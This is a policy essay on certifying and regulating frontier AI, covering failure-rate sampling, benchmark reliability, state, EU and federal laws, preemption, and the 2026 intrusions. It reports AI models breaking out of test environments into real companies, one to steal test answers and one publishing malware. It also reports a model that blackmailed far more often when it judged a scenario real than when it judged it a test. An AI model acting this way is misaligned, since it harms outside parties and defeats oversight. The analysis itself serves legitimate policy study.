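*Bounding the Black Box*, by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposes a two-stage process that separates the political decision from the technical one. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions the certificate covers. In the second, a developer or independent tester estimates the system's failure rate by sampling. The system passes only if the upper limit of the estimate is no higher than δ.

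The sampling works even when a system's inner workings are secret. A tester takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies with glare, scratches or noise. For each copy, the tester records the system's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical adjustment, the curve gives the chance that the system will get an altered copy wrong. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

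Levy and Perl apply the method on paper to a car's emergency braking system. They take aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, according to how often a car encounters each. They call this a proof of concept and have not certified a real car.

The arithmetic is harder than they suggest. They say that developers can calculate the necessary number of samples in advance with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality. For 99% confidence, the formula is:

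n = 4.6 / (2 × margin²)

To show that a failure rate is below one in a billion, the margin of error can be no larger than a billionth, even if nothing fails during the test. That requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests, which would take about 73,000 years at a million tests a second. A simpler method that allows no failures still needs 4.6 billion independent tests. If the acceptable failure rate, δ, is one in a thousand, that method needs only about 4,600. The public decision about acceptable risk therefore also determines whether the test is feasible.

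The checks on the method are encouraging but limited. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where an exact answer was available, the estimates were off by less than one percentage point. That is accurate enough for a limit of one in ten, but not for one in a billion, which is ten million times smaller than one percentage point. With language models, scores often don't follow a bell curve when the tester adds typing errors. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the test conditions until the scores do. A developer could use that freedom to choose easy conditions, much as British manufacturers chose which cladding wall to burn.

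The method also covers only accidental failures, not deliberate attacks. That suits a braking system, but the main fear about virology advice from an AI model is that someone will work hard to get it.

The first stage is probably their strongest contribution because it would supply a number that no major AI framework yet contains. They compare choosing this number to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some deaths in return for mobility. They do not say who should choose it or how, only that the decision must be public and open to challenge.

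### Why the same model can get different results

Even an agreed pass mark would be of little use if the test were unreliable. AI evaluations have three problems that a door test mostly avoids.

Benchmarks become less useful over time. Developers may train on the questions once they are public, deliberately or by accident, and once most models score near the top, the test no longer separates them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks and found no settled practice for retiring old ones. Those working in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions, relying instead on internal adversarial testing, user logs and feedback, which outsiders rarely see. One participant had published a benchmark and did not know whether anybody used it. Five interviews is a very small sample, and the participants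 worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, not weapons. Still, a regulator that simply adopted a published benchmark might be requiring a test that companies do not trust.

NIST's new evaluation programme grades models on data that only the programme holds, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a simulation of six AI developers and 51 groups of customers, hiding the questions and their weights narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulated companies follow rules that the researchers chose, so this result is more a reason for caution than a finding about real companies. Secrecy also means that outsiders have to take a benchmark on trust, whereas anyone can read and repeat the plank test in ICC 500.

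Results also change with the evaluator's effort and the wording of requests. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute let models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) improved results by up to 59%, and they saw no sign of the gains levelling off. An evaluator with a small budget can therefore judge a model safe when a patient attacker would find it useful. *Bounding the Black Box* cites work in which small changes of phrasing or format made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

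Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a safeguard fails on 1% of independent tries, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. ICC 500 deals with this by fixing the plank's weight, its speed and the number of hits. An AI standard would have to fix the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, then raise these limits as computing gets cheaper. Agents are especially difficult to test because the same agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on this problem.

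The third problem is that a model, unlike a steel door, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated in its output that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. What a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. But the gap is large enough that good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behaviour in actual use.

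Evaluators can make test scenarios more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it has detected the test. Both approaches are still developing. Until they improve, a fixed behavioural test in a standard might become less reliable as models become more capable.

### Who should write the pass mark

Because the science is changing this quickly, some scholars want private bodies to take the lead. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend voluntary standards set by consensus in open committees. They call this a "second-best" solution and compare it with regulation as it works in practice, not with an ideal version. Their main argument is that such standards can keep up with AI better than legislation can. The first draft of the AI Act assumed that each AI system would serve one purpose, and legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. A 2024 California bill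 would have applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models using much less computing. Mueller and Yoo argue that the people who build such systems are unlikely to be surprised by advances they made themselves.

The European committees are a difficult case for this view. They are private bodies that work by consensus, and their first harmonised standard came well after the law it supports. Mueller and Yoo admit that the procedures that make a standards body legitimate can also make it slow. Mueller and Yoo may also overestimate how much insiders will share. The developers in Li's interviews kept their most useful evaluations inside their companies, and the British insulation makers did not tell the certifiers everything they knew about their tests.

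The argument about the danger of moving too early is more convincing. In the 1980s many governments backed OSI, a set of computer network standards that committees had designed before anyone had built the whole system. OSI proved too complicated and lost to the internet protocols, which were developed by engineers who required working versions first. An AI safety standard based on an untested evaluation could fail in the same way, or it could stay in use and give false reassurance, as the British Class 0 rating did.

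Abdu and Jacobs (2026) warn in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies talk about AI evaluations as though they were already standards. In other industries, they say, experts first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check products against it, but in AI the evaluations came first. Treating them as standards gives unearned authority to a benchmark that a company wrote, chose and ran on its own product. A company can also pick the benchmarks that suit it, because there are many available and no agreement on which ones matter.

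They also argue that companies use the immaturity of testing to put off regulation. Their example is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and needed funding. That was a fair description then, and Congress could have funded the research while also regulating. But companies could make this argument indefinitely, because testers will always be behind the newest model.

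Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to make sure that standards come before evaluations. The history of building codes only partly supports that order. Engineers tested joints, doors and cladding long before committees knew what to require, and without those tests the committees would have been guessing. The pass mark for a particular product, however, does have to come before the test. A manufacturer should know before it brings in a door for testing that three planks must bounce off it, and should not choose the number afterwards.

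The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Mueller and Yoo defend standards from open committees, not a company's private benchmark, and they take industry capture seriously. They note that under the usual definition of consensus, a committee whose members were only 15% civil society could approve a standard over the objections of nearly all of that group. They suggest requiring agreement within each group of members instead. That would protect minorities better than the American model-code committees where builders held four of 11 seats, but it would also give each group close to a veto.

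The mix of experts on the JTC 21 committee has already caused a dispute. Complainants who had already questioned the Commission about that mix, and about how open CEN and CENELEC have to be, complained about its handling of AI standardisation to the European Ombudsman, which investigates EU institutions.

Testing raises the same problem of independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they selected. That is close to true for most models, although NIST's centre tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 without being chosen by its developer. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and provide funding, so that they depend less on the companies they assess. The funding is probably the more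 important half of the proposal, because accreditation did not stop the British fire laboratory BRE from accommodating its clients.

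## Where AI safety rules bind and why they differ

No published law sets a score that a frontier model must achieve before release, but several laws now make developers publish the limits they set for themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU's AI Act covers many of the same companies. In early December 2026, the US federal government still relied on voluntary commitments while members of Congress worked on bills.

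### What developers must do in each place

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to companies that develop frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they reduce those risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways, such as through a model's help with a biological weapon.

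The developer must then follow its framework. Before it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and release the model. The equivalent for storm shelters would be a law that required every door manufacturer to publish and carry out its own impact test, but did not require the test to use a plank.

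*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way to make rules while the evidence is thin. Writing rules too early may lock in bad policies, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design the precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies some power to check what the companies say. The evidence this produces is supposed to lead to better rules later.

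Checking is the weaker half of the plan. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and the attorney general can sue, but the law does not require either to test a model. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system. Their view is well informed but not detached, because people who worked on their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

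New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law, and New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the act. Illinois has a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission's AI Office can test a model itself, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

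| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Evaluations | Compulsory, with no pass mark | Developers publish their own methods and follow them | Much the same as California |
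| Who checks | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
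| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The maximum penalties differ enormously for a large company. Take a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue:

EU: 3% × $10 billion = $300 million

California: $1 million per violation

The developer would have to break California's law 300 times to owe as much as the EU could demand in a single fine. A lawsuit by California's attorney general would also worry customers and investors, but a company of that size would find it easier to pay the California fine than to delay a major release by a week.

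The computing thresholds are also a weakness, because better training methods may let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer calculations than the law specifies. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but legislators would have to pass them.

### The legal effect of the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act called for the Code of Practice, but the code is not law. Until a harmonised standard is available, Article 55 lets providers rely on an approved code to show that they meet their duties. Signing the code does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard. Signatories still benefit in practice, because the AI Office has said it will focus on whether they follow the code.

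Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that refuses must still show the Commission that it meets the same duties under the Act by other adequate means, which may take more work than signing. The Commission could give the code general validity across the EU through a separate legal act, but its endorsement in August 2025 did not do this.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses. Rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028. The amendments did not change the start dates for general-purpose models. Duties for those models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began must comply by August 2027.

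Late standards were a major reason for the postponement. The EU had set its legal deadlines before the committees had written standards for companies to follow, and when the committees fell behind, legislators moved the deadlines. American states rarely have this problem with building codes because they adopt finished texts.

### How outside standards acquire legal force

AI laws mostly use gentler techniques than incorporation by reference, which Illinois used for ICC 500:

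| Technique | Example | What happens to someone who does not follow the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | Illinois and ICC 500 | The building breaks the law |
| Duty to describe | SB 53 and national or international standards | Nothing, if the developer explains its approach |
| Safe harbour | EU harmonised standards | The company must prove compliance in another way |
| Federal equivalence clause | SB 53 and incident reporting | California's own requirement applies |

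SB 53 imposes a duty to describe. A developer's framework must explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but the law does not name any of them. If NIST finishes its guide to measuring uplift, a large developer in California will have to consider it when describing its approach, but could reject it and use its own method. If the developer's framework says it follows the guide, that promise becomes enforceable, while the guide stays optional for competitors that have not made the same promise.

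A safe harbour gives a company some legal protection for following a standard. The protection may be a presumption of compliance, as in the EU, or a defence in court. Texas's general AI law bans certain uses of AI, but it protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

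The Illinois school rule cites one edition of ICC 500, whereas the Texas law refers to the latest version of a NIST document. NIST could therefore change the conditions for the defence without any vote in Texas. This keeps the law current, which matters more for AI than for shelter doors, but it also gives an agency outside the state some control over state law.

SB 53's equivalence clause lets a developer meet California's incident reporting requirement by following a federal one. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state requirement, and a developer can then declare that it will comply with that instead. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. The clause covers only incident reporting, so a company could not use it to avoid publishing a framework.

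An equivalence clause lets a company satisfy both the state and federal governments with one report, which is much of what companies want from a single national rule. The state still decides whether the federal rule is good enough.

### The White House Accord and federal control of releases

The federal government's main agreement with the companies is the White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord contained four commitments but no dates. The White House task force responsible for the accord adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

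On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The controls are supposed to monitor how well models are aligned and stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

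Four weeks to hire an auditor is very short compared with a three-year code cycle. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also write the "minimum internal standards" themselves, so an auditor may end up checking a client against the client's own rules.

An auditor of technology companies similarly argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, because careful auditors could otherwise lose work to careless ones. The writer would benefit from such rules, but England's experience with building inspectors who competed for customers somewhat supports the argument.

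In June 2026 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By December the reviews seem to have been less than voluntary in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

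If they are right, the United States has something like building permits without a building code. A developer waits for officials to approve a model, but no statute tells the officials what to look for, and the public has seen only parts of the White House testing framework. This arrangement can stop a dangerous model faster than a lawsuit could, but it leaves companies little basis for appealing an unfair refusal and the public little basis for challenging a lax approval. A new president could also end it without Congress.

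### The bills in Congress

In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, private bodies called independent verification organisations would assess the most powerful models. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter compares the process to a crash test. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, would work with other experts to decide how much risk is acceptable. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to act.

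In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced this draft's provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, which would require two outside checks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate, while an auditor would certify that a large developer was following its own framework. The distinction is also useful for judging the White House accord, because a company could fully comply with a framework that is inadequate. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day.

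By early December there were three serious proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft from three House members, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues:

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
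|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Safety requirements | No binding federal standards | Standards set by the government | A licensing system for advanced models |
| Who can block a release | The federal government, if a model is dangerous | The Commerce Secretary | The federal government, by withholding approval |
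| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Of the three, the MONITOR Act's licence looks most like a certificate of occupancy, because a developer could not release a model without it. The SAFE AI Act is closer to having a city inspector on the construction site every day. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them to the public. This should make it harder for a company to choose a convenient test, as the British cladding manufacturers did, although inspectors who work inside a company every day may come to share its views.

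The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties.

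The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, developers would not face most of the new duties until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. States often take much longer than 18 months to adopt a building code, but developers release several generations of models in that time. The government would need some of the 18 months to write standards and hire evaluators. Because the bill would not override stronger state laws, SB 53 would still apply in the meantime.

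None of these bills is close to becoming law. As of September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main proposals with a Republican sponsor, and Trump could veto any of them. In June the White House was still sceptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). But Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework with a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

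### Why the rules differ

California has reason to regulate frontier developers because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The state can easily enforce its rules against them. Its legislators can hear from many people who work on the technology, but they also hear from the industry's lobbyists. In 2024 the governor vetoed a bill tougher than SB 53.

A government can regulate developers based elsewhere. The AI Act applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, and New York's law also applies to models that people use in the state. The EU has few frontier developers of its own, so its companies bear little of the cost. That probably made strict duties easier to pass, just as a storm shelter rule is easier to support when someone else pays for the shelter.

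Differences in legal powers explain some of the gap in penalties. The Commission can investigate a company, fine it and restrict its model across 27 countries. An American state usually has to go to court and consider whether federal law allows its rule. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but a state with a small legal budget may decide not to risk a lawsuit.

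The effect of industry pressure is easiest to see in New York. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of any frontier model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Lobbying and copying both shaped the final law, because SB 53 gave Hochul a ready alternative.

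Anthropic supported SB 53, but in October 2026 Politico published a weaker federal bill that the company had been circulating. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. The Next Web reported that the draft would also have overridden some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. A company can want regulation and still prefer rules that are easy to comply with, just as the home builders who defend older building codes don't oppose all codes.

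Party politics matters too, though the two sides do not split neatly by party. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states that passed frontier laws. When Republican legislators in Utah considered a frontier bill in early 2026, the White House told them it opposed the bill, and the bill failed. Yet Celeste Maloy of Utah, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, praises that act for leaving room for states to set their own safeguards. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called the preemption clause in the June draft a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)).

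States can also save years of work by copying another state's law. Ziosi and colleagues say that California's SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that state and international rules are converging on published safety frameworks. No organisation like the International Code Council arranged this. SB 53 became a model code because legislators elsewhere could see that a governor had signed it and that AI companies could tolerate it.

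Copying a law also spreads its weaknesses. The western model code, for example, spread the welded steel joint that cracked in the Northridge earthquake. If the large developers' frameworks turn out to contain poor tests, every state that copied SB 53 will be relying on those tests.

California's original law may soon change. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 the state's lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. Other states may copy the package too, but a moratorium would burden developers far more than publishing a document, so it will probably meet much stronger resistance.

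### The argument over preemption

The June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of frontier models. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the ban covered training requirements, evaluation standards and conditions for release. It could have applied to the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) by the law firm DLA Piper. States could probably still have regulated how people use AI, for example in hiring.

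Supporters of preemption want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily train a second one to satisfy Illinois. If two states required incompatible tests, or one banned a training method that another allowed, the stricter state would effectively make policy for everyone, including people in other states who did not elect its legislators. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon also takes specialists and secret information that most states do not have.

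The argument for uniform rules is stronger for AI than for buildings. A school in Ohio can follow Ohio's code without affecting a school in Illinois, and builders already adjust to local soil, wind and earthquakes. There is no similar local reason for a model to meet different safety standards in Chicago and Cleveland.

So far, however, the state laws are so similar that the patchwork has not appeared. A company can prepare one framework and adapt it for each state at modest cost. The case for preemption would be much stronger if California passed its moratorium or states began to set different pass marks.

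Opponents object mainly to giving up existing laws for federal ones that may be weaker or may never arrive. In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators for binding standards set by the government, with compulsory independent audits. They also asked Congress to make the federal rules a floor, so that states could add to them. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The Senate had already shown some sympathy for their position in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

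Congress can preempt state AI rules with a floor or a ceiling, and the choice between them can matter more than whether it preempts at all. A floor overrides only weaker state rules. A ceiling also overrides stricter ones, just as some state laws forbid towns to require home sprinklers. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act chose a floor. A floor still lets rules differ from state to state, while a ceiling depends on Congress getting the rules right and keeping them up to date.

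A ceiling can be worse if it blocks state rules before federal duties begin. If a law blocked state rules immediately for three years but, like the SAFE AI Act draft, started most federal duties after 18 months, developers would have few binding duties under state or federal law for half of that period. None of the three December proposals would do this, but a compromise that added the June preemption clause to one of them could. A sensible compromise would suspend a state's requirement only when an equivalent federal one takes effect.

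The history of building codes supports both sides, since central control gave all of Montana a current code but also let California freeze most residential standards in hundreds of cities. Congress had passed so little by December 2026 that states with existing laws would take a considerable risk by giving them up for a promise of federal ones.

### A shared technical body for the states

States could make their rules more consistent without preemption by sharing a technical body. It would write common test methods, and perhaps run the tests, while each state decided what to require. Building codes already work roughly this way, as with ICC 500 and school shelters. State insurance regulators do something similar through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which writes model laws that states can adopt or change.

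For AI, the body could evaluate a new model once and send the same report to every member. California might require extra safeguards after a bad result while another state did nothing, but the developer would face only one set of tests. This would address most of the complaint about incompatible requirements. It would also help small states, which could not afford their own specialists in virology and cyberattacks. A state without a frontier law could join just to receive the reports.

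The body would need qualified staff, who are scarce. NIST's centre already employs some of them and can draw on other agencies for classified knowledge about weapons, which a group of states would find hard to obtain. Duplicating the centre would be wasteful if it did the job well and published its findings. But its tests have no regulatory force of their own, and the White House kept its testing framework secret. States may reasonably want advice that does not depend on who is president.

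Funding the body would also be difficult. If developers paid for their own tests, the body could come to depend on those developers, as the British fire laboratory BRE did on its clients. A legally required levy on every large developer, regardless of its test results, would reduce that problem. The members would also have to refuse any industry group a guaranteed block of votes like the one the ICC gave the home builders.

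## Whether AI rules have waited for incidents

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws before the public learned that AI models had broken into real companies during safety tests. The bills with the toughest controls came afterwards. These dates are good evidence that a warning is enough for light rules, but weak evidence that strict rules need an accident.

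| Date | Rules and proposals | Incidents, warnings and other events |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | EU completes the AI Act | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their first safety frameworks |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes a tougher frontier bill | |
| May 2025 | | Anthropic puts stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because of its test results |
| July and August 2025 | EU Code of Practice; duties for general-purpose models begin | |
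| September to December 2025 | California enacts SB 53; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview; first Claude intrusion, which nobody notices until July |
| By early June 2026 | Illinois passes its frontier bill; Great American AI Act draft | |
| 21 July 2026 | | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July 2026 | First FRONTIER Act | |
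| 30 July to August 2026 | | Anthropic discloses three intrusions; OpenAI announces its first pause |
| September 2026 | California laws on AI evaluators and auditors; White House accord | More disclosures; developers call for a slowdown; OpenAI's second pause |
| November 2026 | | Democrats win control of Congress |
| By early December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act draft and MONITOR Act | |

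Before July 2026, the right-hand column lists no disaster or publicly known accident. Legislators acted on test results, forecasts and the models' growing abilities.

Rules on children and chatbots seem to follow the pattern of building codes more closely. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Adam's Law, a Californian measure that requires companion chatbots to have crisis protocols and outside child safety audits. Americans usually name a law after a person because that person came to harm, so the name suggests that an incident prompted the measure.

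### The intrusions of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of their hacking ability. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to see what they could do. They got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to get them, although nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident."

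The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

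The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, which reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data, recognised that the system was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered whether its targets were real, concluded that they were not, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic found this pattern encouraging but warned that three isolated cases cannot show that newer models behave better.

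Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September, when it disclosed a fourth incident, it judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and called the behaviour misaligned. An unnoticed internet connection does not explain every case. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The model had been given internet access deliberately for that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

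CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. Google disclosed a similar case in September, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites.

OpenAI slowed its own work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In late September it paused training of its most capable models, then said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Anthropic had said in August that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according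 to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The incidents showed legislators that OpenAI's models could break into a company with a working security team. A benchmark score could not have shown this, because a model that does well on hacking exercises might still fail against such a company. But the models were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and Anthropic says such safeguards would have blocked what its own models did. The intrusions are therefore strong evidence about models without safeguards, but much weaker evidence about the ones on sale.

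### How the proposals changed

The first FRONTIER Act is best counted as a bill from before the incidents, although it appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure and a week before Anthropic's. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stamped the morning of 22 July, and a bill like this would have taken more than a night to write. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) also describes it as part of the framework that the sponsors had released in June.

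The July bill was already fairly strict, which makes the contrast with later bills smaller. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it required yearly outside audits and set deadlines for reporting incidents. It also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. DLA Piper notes that the June draft also required outside audits. Legislators had therefore drafted requirements for outside audits and emergency powers to restrict models before the intrusions came to light.

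The three December proposals added more control in ordinary times, such as the MONITOR Act's licences and the SAFE AI Act's resident government evaluators. None kept the June draft's block on state rules.

One provision, the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, looks like a direct response to the summer's events. It covers unintended actions that harm outsiders, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. A licensing system is harder to trace to those events, because almost any worry about AI could have led to one.

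Despite these proposals, the federal government has made few binding rules since July. In mid-September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax," then signed the voluntary White House accord with the companies on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

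In early September, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which sets up one for registering AI auditors. Bills usually take months to pass, so both were probably well advanced before anyone had heard of the intrusions.

### Other explanations for the stricter bills

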